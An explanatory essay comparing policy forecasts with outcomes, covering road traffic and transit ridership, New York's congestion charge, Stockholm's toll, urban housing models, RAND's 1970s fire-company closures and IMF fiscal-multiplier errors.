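*Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (Hoque, 2022) compares forecast and actual traffic for 1,291 road projects in six American states and four European countries. Actual traffic was 6% below the forecast on average. The mean absolute deviation, which counts misses in either direction, was 17%. NCHRP Report 934, published by the National Academies, draws on the same research and reports that actual traffic on 90% of projects was between 38% below and 37% above the forecast. For a road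 forecast to carry 20,000 vehicles a day, the average miss would be 3,400 vehicles, and the 90% range would be 12,400 to 27,400.

Traffic forecasts are often accurate enough for deciding how wide to build a road. In 95% of cases, the forecast was accurate to within half a lane's worth of traffic. But forecasts were much better for busy roads than for quiet ones. On stretches that carry at least 60,000 vehicles a day, the average error was about 12%, compared with 25% for all stretches. This makes a policy's side effects harder to predict, because drivers who avoid a toll or a traffic jam often end up on smaller streets, where the forecasts are least accurate.

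Forecasts have become more accurate over time. Roads that opened in the 1990s carried 15% more traffic than forecast, with an average error of 28%. Better data and models may explain some of the improvement, but the National Academies also suggest that forecasting got easier. States now build fewer big projects, and two trends that had pushed traffic above the forecasts, rising car ownership and the growing number of women in paid work, had largely ended by the 2000s. The projects also aren't a random sample, because the researchers used whatever records agencies had kept.

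### Why the forecasts missed

The economy explains much of the average error. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year a road opened was associated with about 3% less traffic. Hoque estimates that without the high unemployment of 2008 to 2014, traffic would have been 1% above the forecasts on average instead of 6% below. A traffic model takes the number of jobs as an input, so even a perfect model of drivers would not have predicted the recession.

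The National Academies also examined six projects in detail, and all of them attracted less traffic than forecast. A bypass in Cynthiana, Kentucky, carried 27% less traffic than forecast, mainly because forecasters had expected too much traffic from outside the area. Correcting the inputs reduced the error to 8%. The Indian Street Bridge in Florida carried 60% less than forecast, and correcting the figures for jobs, population and fuel prices reduced the error only to 56%. The researchers couldn't explain the rest. The bridge's model had passed a reasonable validation against existing traffic, which shows that a model can describe the present fairly well and still badly misjudge a change.

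The South Bay Expressway, a private toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before the recession. When traffic fell short of the forecast, the operator raised the tolls, which drove away more drivers, and the operator went bankrupt in 2010. The regional planning agency later bought the road and cut the tolls. A toll road forecast depends on how the road's owner responds if the forecast is wrong, but few models include the owner's decisions.

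Public transport forecasts did worse than road forecasts. Across 164 large projects, Hoque found ridership about 25% below forecast on average. Part of the shortfall came from a general decline in American ridership between 2012 and 2018. Hoque attributes this decline mostly to new options such as ride-hailing (which a forecaster in 2005 could hardly have included) and shared bikes, along with cheaper petrol and higher fares.

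### The level of traffic and the effect of a policy

All these figures measure errors in the level of traffic, which is the number of vehicles on a road after it opens. A council considering a toll needs to know the toll's effect, $T_1 - T_0$, where $T_1$ is traffic with the toll and $T_0$ is traffic without it. If hats mark the forecasts, the error in the predicted effect is

$$(\hat{T}_1 - \hat{T}_0) - (T_1 - T_0) = (\hat{T}_1 - T_1) - (\hat{T}_0 - T_0)$$

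An error in the effect is therefore the difference between two errors in levels, and these can cancel or add up.

Suppose a model forecasts that 50,000 cars a day will cross a bridge without a toll and 45,000 with one. A recession then cuts all traffic by a fifth, so 36,000 cars cross with the toll and 40,000 would have crossed without it. The forecast for the tolled bridge is 9,000 cars too high, but the toll reduced traffic by 10%, as the model predicted. Now suppose there is no recession, but a nearby factory closes, so only 46,000 cars would have crossed without the toll. If 45,000 cross with it, the forecast for the tolled bridge is correct, but the toll reduced traffic by only 1,000 cars instead of the predicted 5,000.

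Once the toll has started, nobody can count $T_0$, the traffic there would have been without it. The record of 1,291 projects therefore shows how well planners predict traffic, but reveals much less about how well they predict a policy's effects.

### Traffic that new roads create

Transport models tend to get induced travel wrong. When a city widens a road, trips get faster, so some people drive more often, shop farther away, stop taking the bus or eventually move farther from work. Their extra driving uses up some of the time that the wider road was meant to save. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that when an American metropolitan area had 10% more lane-miles of interstate highway, driving on those highways was about 10% higher.

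A model understates induced travel if it holds fixed something that people would change. A model that assigns a fixed table of trips to roads can show drivers switching to a widened road, but not people making extra trips. In 2012, Petter Næss and colleagues ran a proposed Copenhagen road through a transport model with and without short-term induced traffic. Including this traffic reduced the projected time savings, worsened the environmental effects and considerably lowered the benefit-cost ratio. Even the version with induced traffic left out long-term responses, such as changes in where people live.

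In 2020, Jamey Volker, Amy Lee and Susan Handy compared the official environmental reviews of five highway expansions in California with estimates based on published research. They found that the reviews often ignored or underestimated induced travel. Because the estimates relied on an average response rather than a count of new trips on each highway, they can't show how large the error was in any single case.

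A new road can carry less traffic than forecast and still increase driving across the region over the next ten years. Comparisons of forecast and actual traffic can miss this induced travel because they count vehicles on a particular road, usually soon after it opens. An AI system that tested road plans in a model without induced travel would favor widening roads too much, and first-year traffic counts might not reveal the mistake.

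### New York's toll, as modelled and as charged

New York's congestion charge provides a rare chance to check predicted side effects as well as the intended effect. Since January 5, 2025, drivers have paid to enter Manhattan's streets at or below 60th Street, though the highways along the two rivers remain free. The peak charge for a car is $9. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), whose bridges and tunnels agency runs the charge, tested it in advance with the region's official travel-demand model.

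MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Environmental Assessment* (2022) covered seven versions of the charge, with peak car tolls from $9 to $23. The model predicted that they would reduce vehicles entering the area by 15.4% to 19.9%. None of the seven matches the charge that drivers now pay. Even the $9 version had higher truck tolls and no credit for drivers who had already paid a tunnel toll. The state's governor paused the programme in 2024, and the agencies brought it back with lower tolls that will rise in stages. MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) gave new forecasts for each stage.

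| Version | Vehicles entering | Distance driven | Net revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven original versions, $9 to $23 | −15.4% to −19.9% | −7.1% to −9.2% | $1.0–1.5 billion |
| $15, planned for 2031 | −17.3% | −8.9% | $0.9 billion |
| $12, planned for 2028 | −15.5% | −7.6% | $0.7 billion |
| $9, forecast | −13.4% | −6.4% | $0.5 billion |
| $9, first-year results | −11% | −5.8% | On course for over $0.5 billion |

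The last row comes from MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers January to October 2025 for entries and January to September for distance driven. The forecasts for the toll that New York charged were close to the results. The original forecasts of 15% to 20% were for seven other policies, so comparing the 11% with them would make the model seem much less accurate than it was.

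New York's forecast also shows how an error in predicted traffic can hide an error in the predicted effect of a toll. The MTA based its forecast on conditions before the pandemic, so the model put entries without a toll at 716,150 on an average weekday in 2023. The actual count was about 640,000 in both 2022 and 2023. The model's predicted 13.4% reduction would leave about 620,000 entries with the $9 toll, but the actual weekday average in 2025 was about 573,000. Because traffic was 8% lower than forecast, the toll seems to have done better than planners expected. However, entries fell by only about a tenth from the actual count of 640,000, slightly less than the predicted reduction.

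### How certain is the 11%?

The 11% is an estimate, because nobody could count the vehicles that would have entered Manhattan in 2025 without the toll. The MTA took counts from a typical October weekday in 2022 and 2023 and adjusted them for weekends and for each month's usual traffic on the bridges and tunnels. It then compared the result with the entries that toll cameras and readers recorded. The toll's effect was closer to 13%, almost exactly the forecast, if traffic would otherwise have grown 2% by 2025, and about 9% if it would have shrunk 2%.

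The figure for distance driven is less certain. A data company supplied two estimates, one from general GPS data and the other from internet-connected vehicles. For the toll zone, the first shows a fall of 3.7% and the second 10.5%, which the MTA averaged to get 7.1%. For the larger area that the model covered, which includes the free highways and the crossings, the two estimates are 3.2% and 8.4%. The forecast of 6.4% lies between them, and its error could be about half a percentage point or about three.

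A MATSim model of New York by He and colleagues had predicted 127,000 fewer car trips from a toll of about $9, while the Regional Plan Association's spreadsheet had predicted 59,000. The actual reduction was about 72,000 entries a day. These figures don't show which model was better, because the spreadsheet was based on a different toll design and because trips and entries are different measures. A driver who goes into Manhattan and home again makes two trips but only one entry.

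Some drivers changed when they travelled. The only hour with more weekday entries than before the toll was 4:00 to 5:00 a.m., just before the peak rate begins. The Bologna simulation also showed that drivers might hurry in before charging started. In New York the effect was small and, because the peak period starts so early, happened when the streets were nearly empty.

Ten months is too short to tell whether faster streets will attract new drivers. Weekday speeds in the zone and on the free highways were 8.6% higher in March 2025 than a year earlier, but only 2.1% higher in October. The smaller gain in October may be normal variation, since July's gain was also small, but induced travel would cause the same kind of decline.

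### Trucks in the South Bronx

The most controversial forecast concerned the South Bronx, a poor area with busy highways and high rates of asthma. The official model predicted that some truck drivers would avoid the toll by going around Manhattan. In most of the original versions, this added 170 to 704 trucks a day to the Cross Bronx Expressway. The higher figure is about 3% of the expressway's truck traffic.

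Traffic counts from the spring before the toll and the spring after it don't show such an increase. The MTA reports these changes:

| Highway | All traffic | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway | −7.4% | −4.3% |
| Major Deegan Expressway, Bronx | −7.1% | −9.2% |
| Trans-Manhattan Expressway | +1.2% | −2.2% |
| Brooklyn-Queens Expressway | −5.0% | −10.2% |
| Van Wyck Expressway, Queens (comparison site) | −0.2% | −7.4% |

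Daily truck traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway fell from 23,481 to 22,463, but this before-and-after comparison does not show that the forecast was wrong. Truck traffic also fell by 7.4% on the Van Wyck Expressway, where the model predicted no effect. If trucks on the Cross Bronx had followed the same trend, the daily count would have dropped to about 21,740. By this estimate, the toll added about 720 trucks a day, slightly more than the model's highest forecast.

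That conclusion would be just as hasty, because most of the counts, apparently including those on the Van Wyck, lasted only about two days at a time. An error of a few percentage points at that one site would be enough to account for the extra trucks. The same method also implies that the toll removed over 10,000 vehicles a day from the Cross Bronx, which is hard to believe because the toll is charged several miles away. Roadworks, crashes or other local changes probably account for much of the difference.

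Truck counts from Manhattan provide better evidence. The number of trucks entering the toll zone and the free highways fell by only about 500 a day, or 2%. A truck that detours through the Bronx to avoid the zone drops out of this count, so if the estimate is right, no more than about 500 trucks a day can have switched to the Cross Bronx. The largest forecast increase therefore probably didn't happen, but the counts are too crude to rule out a smaller one.

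Drivers also had less reason to detour than in most of the forecasts. Small trucks now pay $14.40 at peak times, whereas six of the seven original versions would have charged them between $18 and $65. The overnight toll is 75% below the peak rate, partly to discourage trucks from diverting. The agencies' response to the forecast made it less likely to come true, which is good for the Bronx but makes the model's accuracy harder to judge.

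### What the warnings led to

The warning about trucks had useful consequences, even if it was a false alarm. The agencies committed $100 million over five years to 13 communities where the model predicted more truck traffic and where people already suffered from pollution and chronic disease. The money will pay for air filters in schools, an asthma centre in the Bronx and cleaner refrigeration units for up to 1,000 trucks and trailers at the Hunts Point produce market. The MTA says it will make these investments whether or not traffic has increased.

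For this purpose, the model only had to identify places where extra traffic was plausible and would do the most harm, not predict the number of trucks accurately. The cost is about $20 million a year, compared with net revenue of around $500 million. That seems reasonable to guard against a harm that officials might otherwise have noticed only after several years, especially as cleaner equipment and asthma care are useful in any case. But if the alarm is false, the money could have gone to communities with worse problems unrelated to the toll.

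The simulation also revealed a loophole before drivers could use it. Some simulated drivers avoided the toll by going north on the free highway along the East River, leaving it at East Houston Street and turning back south. The agencies decided to charge for this manoeuvre, which they estimated would prevent 25% to 35% of the increase in cars on the highway. Finding loopholes early is one of the best uses of a policy test, and here it required only that the model include the relevant ramps and drivers who prefer to avoid tolls.

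Other warnings led to checks at particular places. The MTA agreed to measure conditions before and after the toll and to fix any serious problem. By January 2026 it had results for three of the four kinds of problem:

| Predicted problem | Places checked | Places with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded stairs or escalators in stations | 5 | 1 |
| Longer delays or queues on highways | 3 | 0 |
| Worse traffic at junctions | 4 | 1 |

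In November 2025 the MTA increased the speed of the crowded escalator at the 14th Street-Union Square subway station from 100 to 120 feet per minute. Subway use had been growing for years, so the toll may not have caused the crowding, but passengers benefit from a faster escalator either way. The lower toll may have prevented some of the other predicted problems. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation* (2024) found that some of the originally predicted adverse effects would not occur under the $15 version.

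Problems appeared at two of the 12 places, which suggests that the model, or the thresholds planners applied to its output, led to too many predicted problems. The MTA concludes that there were fewer adverse effects than predicted. But these checks took place where the model had predicted trouble, so they can reveal false alarms but are poorly suited to finding harms the model missed. The table would omit a junction that got much worse if it wasn't on the list.

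### Three answers on air quality

The environmental review predicted no significant change in air quality. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (August 2026) found the same after a full year of the toll. The department expanded its monitoring network and took extra measurements near highways where the model had predicted more traffic. It then estimated what pollution would have been without the toll, accounting for weather, seasons, long-term trends and changes at a comparison site. Differences between measured and estimated pollution weren't statistically significant in the toll zone or at the neighbourhood sites. The department notes one exception near the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, where one pollutant improved less than expected.

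The department chose the Van Wyck Expressway as the comparison site because drivers there have no parallel route and because the official model predicted that the toll wouldn't change the expressway's traffic. The second reason is somewhat circular, since the study is partly a check on that model. If the toll did reduce truck traffic on the Van Wyck, the air there would have improved, and the department would have underestimated the improvement elsewhere. If the toll sent extra trucks there, the study could have missed an increase in pollution at the other sites. The lack of a parallel route is a better reason because it doesn't depend on the model.

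Two other studies found changes in fine-particle pollution. A team at Cornell University estimated that it fell by 22% in the toll zone in the first six months. Researchers linked to Columbia University, working with a community group, reported that it rose in the South Bronx after the toll began.

The Cornell estimate is hard to reconcile with the amount of traffic that disappeared. According to the NYC Health Department, vehicles produce about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions. If driving in the zone fell by 7.1%, a rough estimate of the reduction in emissions is

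$$0.14 \times 0.071 \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. Even removing every vehicle would cut emissions by only 14%. The Cornell team studied daily peaks, which traffic may affect more than it affects averages, and vehicles probably account for a larger share of the pollution beside a busy Manhattan street. But these differences would have to be very large to turn 1% into 22%. The department's monitors are also better suited to measuring what people breathe over a whole season.

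Few trucks can have diverted, so by the same arithmetic the toll is unlikely to have caused a large increase in pollution in the South Bronx. Local residents still have reason to want better data, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing changed, and a 1% change in fine particles would probably be too small for this network to detect. The department's statement that the toll "didn't increase pollution" at the neighbourhood sites is therefore a little stronger than its test can support, which is that any change was too small to detect.

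### Stockholm's charge, switched on, off and on again

Stockholm provides much clearer evidence of cause and effect. In a trial from January to July 2006, the city charged drivers to cross a line around its centre. It dropped the charge for a year, then brought it back permanently in August 2007. Traffic across the line fell by about 20% during the trial, rose almost to its old level when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge returned. An economic slump or a change in fuel prices is very unlikely to have produced that pattern. New York has introduced its charge but not removed it, so estimates of its effect depend much more on assumptions about what would have happened without it.

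In 2013, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues compared Stockholm's forecasts with the results. They concluded that the city's transport model had predicted the main effects well enough for planners to make the right decisions. Those effects included the fall in traffic at bottlenecks, the rise in public transport use and the impact on the roads around the city, where planners had worried that drivers would divert. The model also did considerably better than experts who relied on their own judgement.

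Stockholm's model had one major failure. It used a static calculation, like New York's, so it didn't predict how much less time drivers would spend in queues. When a road is slightly over capacity, removing a small share of the cars can eliminate most of the queue. In New York, for example, entries fell by 11%, while morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by an average of 23%, and by 51% in the Holland Tunnel, according to the MTA.

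In Stockholm, this error led planners to underestimate a benefit. The same error could hide a harm if a policy sent a few hundred extra cars onto a nearly full road. The model would predict a small increase in traffic, but drivers would face a long queue.

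## Housing, fire-service and economic models compared with what happened

Housing forecasts take much longer to check than traffic forecasts. Modellers have still given firm advice about housing, sometimes without comparing their model with any real city.

### Forrester's case against low-income housing

In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, simulated an imaginary city over 250 years. The city's land area is fixed, while the amounts of three types of business, three of housing and three of people change. As it ages, premium housing becomes workers' housing and then housing for the "underemployed", Forrester's term for the city's poorest group. The Harvard Crimson (1971) gave the normal lifespans of these three types as about 30, 50 and 50 years.

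Forrester tested four ways of helping that group in the model: creating jobs, providing training, subsidizing welfare and education, and building cheap housing. According to Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, all four brought some short-term improvement but then left the simulated city worse off. Forrester concluded that cities should demolish slum housing and replace it with new businesses. In a recollection quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, he called building low-cost housing "the most damaging policy".

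In the model, cheap new housing attracts poor people from elsewhere and takes up land that businesses could have used, so more people compete for fewer jobs. Bartelet explains in *Slum dynamics* that the stock of underemployed housing can grow when workers' housing decays or when public programmes build low-cost homes. The model therefore treats a new public flat and a decaying tenement as the same kind of housing, which helps explain why housing programmes appear to create slums.

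A more serious objection is that Forrester's model leaves out a policy's effects on neighboring towns. Suppose a city demolishes the homes of 10,000 poor residents, new businesses hire 3,000 of them, and the other 7,000 leave. Unemployment in the city falls, but the model can't show crowding or unemployment in the next town because it treats the city's surroundings as unchanging. A toll can similarly push traffic into another district.

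How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A mayor might care mainly about one city, but a national department can't count it as a success when poor people leave one American city for another. Using the model for national policy would therefore be misuse, even if every equation in it were right for a single city. Ulak's *Diagrammatic Abstractions* traces Forrester's ideas into planning at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

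Forrester also set many of the model's relationships by judgement instead of estimating them from data. In *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, Babcock (1972) looked for biases in the assumptions and examined how the policy predictions changed once the model fitted urban data. In *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*, Jarzynka and Richardson (2006) built a rival model and compared it with Forrester's by simulating actual US housing policies. Comparing models can expose a doubtful assumption but can't establish which model is right about a real city.

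### UrbanSim from 1980 to 2000

UrbanSim's developers tested their model by starting it with 1980 data on Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, and comparing its results with the actual number of households in each zone in 1994. Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell repeated the test with 100 sets of plausible inputs in *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding* (2007). The correlation between simulated and actual household numbers ranged from 0.84 for the worst-fitting set to 0.93 for the best, where 1 would be perfect.

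These correlations overstate the model's skill, because most of the homes occupied in 1994 already existed in 1980. A forecast of no change might also have scored well. Predicting which neighbourhoods will grow or shrink is a harder test. *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?*, by the company that sells UrbanSim, reports a correlation of 0.734 between predicted and actual changes in households over a decade in Kansas City. That would account for about 54% of the variation in household change between neighbourhoods, which is impressive if independent researchers can reproduce it.

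Ševčíková and colleagues also wanted to know how far a forecast might be wrong. Their method, Bayesian melding, uses past errors to put a range around each prediction. They ran each of the 100 input sets twice from 1980 to 2000, with different random seeds. Then they gave each set a weight according to how well it had matched the 1994 data, and combined the results:

$$p(N_k) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(m_{ik} + b,\ v_i)$$

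Here $N_k$ is the number of households in zone $k$ in 2000, $w_i$ is the weight of input set $i$, and $m_{ik}$ is its average prediction for the zone. The correction for overall bias, $b$, and the variance of the errors, $v_i$, both come from the 1994 comparison, scaled up for the longer period. (The calculation uses square roots of household numbers, so that errors in large and small zones are comparable.)

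The 90% ranges contained the true number of households in 88% of the 265 zones. Ranges based only on repeated runs with the usual inputs contained it in 38% of zones. A larger experiment with 3,000 runs left that 38% almost unchanged, because differences between seeds accounted for very little of the error. The variance of the model's errors against real data was about 200 times the variance between seeds.

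The ranges were much narrower for large areas than for small ones:

| Area, by travel time from the centre | Zones | Average prediction | Range | Actual households in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 680 | 288–1,155 | 649 |
| 9 minutes | 21 | 4,893 | 3,542–6,281 | 4,367 |
| 10 minutes | 49 | 13,693 | 10,564–16,712 | 13,644 |
| 11 minutes | 76 | 24,587 | 19,674–28,950 | 24,249 |

A planner could use the last row to size a water main. The first row is too uncertain to show whether a policy would gradually empty a neighbourhood, a side effect that does not show up in citywide totals.

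The test was also easier than a real forecast because Ševčíková and colleagues, for illustration, centred their assumptions about the region's growth on the true figures for 2000. Planners in 1978 had expected a population of 379,500 in 2000, about 17% more than the 322,977 who lived there. The ranges also reflect the model's errors while the city developed in its usual way, so they may be too narrow for a policy that changes how people choose homes.

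Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell later applied the method to a real decision, whether Seattle needed to replace the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway that carried about 110,000 cars a day. In *Uncertain benefits* (2011), they combined UrbanSim with the region's travel model and compared removing the road with replacing it at equal capacity. On the eight commuting routes that used the viaduct, the models predicted that removal would add a median of about six minutes, but every 95% range for the change included zero. Washington State's study had predicted that a morning trip through the city would take about 10 minutes longer with improved streets and transit than with a new elevated road, and gave no range.

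The model therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a long delay from none, when officials were planning to spend over $4 billion. Seattle closed the viaduct in January 2019, about three weeks before the replacement tunnel opened, and the gridlock many people had feared mostly did not happen. But commuters can work from home or postpone trips for three weeks, so the closure is weak evidence about the effects of removing the viaduct permanently.

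### How many homes will a zoning change produce?

Since January 2022, California's Senate Bill 9 has let many owners of single-family lots build duplexes or split their land. In 2021, researchers at the Terner Center in Berkeley estimated that the law would make roughly 700,000 additional homes financially feasible. After the first year, the center surveyed 13 cities and found fewer than 300 applications to build homes under the law.

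The calculation may still have been right despite that gap. A project is feasible if it would make money, but the owner may not want to build, may not be able to borrow or may never have heard of the law. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022. The 700,000 figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of construction, and a council that needs to know how many homes people will build needs much more than a count of profitable projects.

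San Francisco's 2025 rezoning produced a similar disagreement between two city departments. The Family Zoning Plan allows taller buildings or more homes on over 92,000 lots. SF Planning's *Family Zoning Plan* (2025) and the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Family Zoning Plan* (2025) give very different numbers:

| Estimate | Homes | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| State requirement | about 36,000 | Extra capacity the city must plan for by 2031 |
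| SF Planning, base zoning | 40,000 | Capacity |
| SF Planning, optional local rules | 64,000 | Capacity |
| Controller, weak housing market | 8,504 | Extra homes built from 2026 to 2045 |
| Controller, strong housing market | 14,646 | Extra homes built from 2026 to 2045 |

Mission Local (2025) reported that the plan would produce less than half the homes the state hoped for. That is a fair warning that new zoning alone won't get the homes built, but it isn't evidence that SF Planning miscounted. The Controller's Office says its model doesn't replace the city's capacity estimates. SF Planning also used UrbanSim to look for the largest profitable project on each lot, which is closer to the Terner Center's approach.

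The Controller's Office based its forecast on which lots developers had built on between 2004 and 2024. One equation estimates the chance that a lot will get new housing within 20 years, and another estimates how many homes it would hold. The forecast is

$$E = \sum_j P_j U_j$$

where $P_j$ is the chance for lot $j$ and $U_j$ is the number of homes. If 80,000 small lots each had a 0.5% chance of gaining ten homes, the city could expect 4,000.

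The forecast is weak where it extrapolates from old zoning to new. The office had very few examples of apartment buildings on single-family lots, so it treated lots using the new local rules as if they were in an existing zone that limits the size of buildings but not the number of homes. In the first equation, this change in zoning alone multiplies the odds of development by about 156. But developers may have chosen the existing zones for other reasons, such as large lots or willing sellers, which the equation only partly accounts for. If so, the forecast is too high. It could also be too low, because the model may miss the effects of recent laws that make building easier.

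The two departments count different land. The Controller's Office expects 239 publicly owned lots to provide 3,483 of the 8,504 homes in a weak market, about 41%, although it notes that this depends on what the owners decide. SF Planning leaves public land out of its count, so averaging the two results would make no sense.

The Controller's Office did look for side effects. It estimated that the rezoning would cause the loss of 463 to 1,031 existing homes and cost displaced businesses $16 million to $28 million a year. It also predicted lower housing prices. With a price elasticity of −0.7 for demand and 0.1 for supply, 2% more homes would lower prices by

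$$\frac{2.0\%}{0.7 + 0.1} = 2.5\%$$

The office concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs of displacing businesses by about 22 to 1. That ratio leaves out the harm to tenants, because the office had no meaningful way to estimate how many would face eviction or how many rent-controlled homes would be lost. City and state law restrict the demolition of such homes, which has been rare, but the rezoning makes it more profitable.

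The city adopted the plan in December 2025, according to SF Planning, so it is too early to compare either department's figures with actual construction. The Controller's Office reports how well its equations fit past data, but it does not report a backcast. It could do one by estimating the model from the first ten years of its data and predicting the next ten.

### The fire companies that New York closed

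New York's use of computer models to cut fire services in the 1970s had much more serious consequences. Fire alarms in the city had almost doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, and the city hired the RAND Corporation, a research organization best known for military work, to help. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is partly an insider's account, because Peter Kolesar was one of RAND's modellers.

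The team chose response time as its main measure of the fire department's performance. Its best-known result is that average travel distance falls with the square root of the number of available fire companies. (A company is a crew with its engine or ladder truck.) At a constant speed, the average travel time is

$$T = k\sqrt{\frac{A}{C - U}}$$

where $A$ is the area of a district, $C$ is its number of companies, $U$ is the number that are busy, and $k$ depends on speed and street layout.

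Suppose two districts are the same size. The first has 16 available fire companies and an average travel time of 1 minute, and the second has 4 available companies and an average of 2 minutes. Closing one company adds about 2 seconds to the average trip in the first district and 19 seconds in the second, so a planner who wants to protect response times will close companies where there are many. But the city had put many companies in those places because they had many dangerous fires. If the first district has ten times as many fires, the total delay across all fires is about the same in both, and a fire in a crowded tenement may do much more damage in those few seconds.

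In November 1972 the city closed six companies and moved seven others. As a budget crisis deepened, the mayor's office asked for more cuts, and the department used RAND's models to find the closures that would reduce fire protection least. By Green and Kolesar's count, it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 companies by 1978. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, in part because the city could cite its analysis.

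The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace have criticized this work since the 1970s. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, they object that the models counted response time only until firefighters reached the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a tenement than in a house. The models also compared districts within broad hazard classes, so a district could lose a company if its responses were faster than others in its class. To check travel speeds, the team timed 2,000 trips, but only 15 units made them, and none of those units were engines or in the Bronx.

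The choice of objective was probably a much bigger weakness than the travel-time formula. Green and Kolesar report that researchers have confirmed the formula in other cities. They also report that firefighters who opposed the study threw some of its stopwatches against firehouse walls. RAND's modellers knew that response time was only a proxy, and *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed the use of such measures and the difficulty of handling rare events such as deaths. According to the Wallaces, Edward Ignall later proposed comparing fire records with property damage to find out what a minute of response time was worth. The city went ahead with the closures without knowing that value.

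The models also left out the possibility that slower responses would cause more fires. A fire that burns longer keeps fire companies busy, which delays the response to the next one. It can also leave a building empty, and empty buildings attract more fires and drive away the neighbours. The Wallaces describe this as a contagious process and argue that the cuts made it much worse. A model that assumes alarm rates will stay at past levels can't predict this increase in fires.

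From 1970 to 1981 the Bronx lost more than 100,000 homes, about 20% of its housing, according to Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* (2025). The dispute is about how much of this loss the closures caused.

The journalist Joe Flood's book *The Fires* puts much of the blame on RAND's models and on John O'Hagan, the fire chief who used them. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, a member of the chief's family, replied in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood* that alarms had risen sharply before any closures and that RAND wasn't present when the department made its decisions. She also notes that the city recorded 310 fire deaths in 1970, when the department was at its largest, and 245 in 1975, when it had about 20% fewer firefighters. These figures are evidence against the cuts having caused a surge in deaths, but they are a poor measure of housing loss, since a building can burn down after everyone has escaped.

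The two sides also count closures over different periods. Fire Engineering (2012) cites the Wallaces' figure of 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe counts from 1965 to 1977 and finds that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five. Both counts could be accurate, because the city had opened many companies in poor districts in the late 1960s. But starting in 1965 hides what happened after the models were introduced, when fires were still very frequent.

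The fires also had other causes. American cities outside New York burned in the 1970s too. The historian Bench Ansfield found that insurance could pay landlords more for a burned building than they could get by keeping it, according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*. *The Bronx Is Burning*, a 2025 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studied government-backed insurance plans that 26 states introduced in the 1960s. It compared neighbourhoods likely to have access to the plans with other neighbourhoods, in both participating and non-participating states, before and after the plans began. It found that the plans led to significant disinvestment in housing. Better fire protection would have saved some buildings, but it wouldn't have removed landlords' financial incentive for arson.

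Politics also affected which companies closed. Green and Kolesar acknowledge some "overtly political" considerations, and the Wallaces say that neighbourhoods with more influence often got their companies back. RAND's analysts had found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening. They proposed several ways to match staffing to demand, but the union defeated every proposal. So a change that might have made some closures unnecessary had already been ruled out when the models were used to look for the least harmful ones.

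The closures probably made the fires worse, because they took fire companies from some of the busiest districts during a crisis. Nobody has convincingly separated their effect from those of arson, abandonment and poverty. The modellers erred by relying on a proxy that they hadn't linked to lives or homes lost. City officials then misused the results by treating the least harmful set of closures as evidence that closing companies was safe. An AI system that ranks budget cuts by a simulated score could likewise lead officials to believe that the top-ranked cuts are safe.

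### Growth forecasts and budget cuts

Economic forecasters have a longer record to check, and one of their clearest failures was in forecasting the effects of a policy. After the 2008 financial crisis, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits. The damage to the economy depends on the fiscal multiplier, the amount national output falls for each euro of cuts or tax increases.

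In "Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers" (2013), Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested whether forecasters had underestimated it. They took forecasts made in early 2010 for 26 European economies and estimated

$$g_i - \hat{g}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{c}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g_i$ is country $i$'s actual growth over 2010 and 2011, $\hat{g}_i$ is the forecast, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the planned reduction in the deficit as a percentage of GDP. If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, $\beta$ should have been about zero, because they already knew about the plans.

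Blanchard and Leigh found a $\beta$ of about −1.1, with a standard error of about 0.3. A country that planned cuts worth 3% of GDP therefore fell short of its growth forecast by about 3.3 percentage points more than a country that planned none. If forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, as Blanchard and Leigh thought likely, the true one was around 1.6. A €10 billion cut that was expected to shrink the economy by €5 billion would then have shrunk it by about €16 billion.

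Critics pointed out that the countries with the deepest cuts also had the worst debt crises, which could have slowed growth by themselves. The European Commission argued that rising borrowing costs explained much of the pattern. Blanchard and Leigh adjusted for several signs of financial trouble that were visible when the forecasts were made, and the result held. Adjusting for later increases in borrowing costs is harder to justify. If cuts damage growth, lenders may worry and charge more, so the adjustment would remove part of the harm that Blanchard and Leigh were trying to measure.

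With only 26 countries, a few could also strongly affect the result. When the IMF published a first version in 2012, the Financial Times reported that the result depended on including Greece and Germany. The 2013 paper used methods that give less weight to unusual countries and still found a strong relationship. The relationship was weaker in forecasts for later years, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistakes or because the multiplier had fallen.

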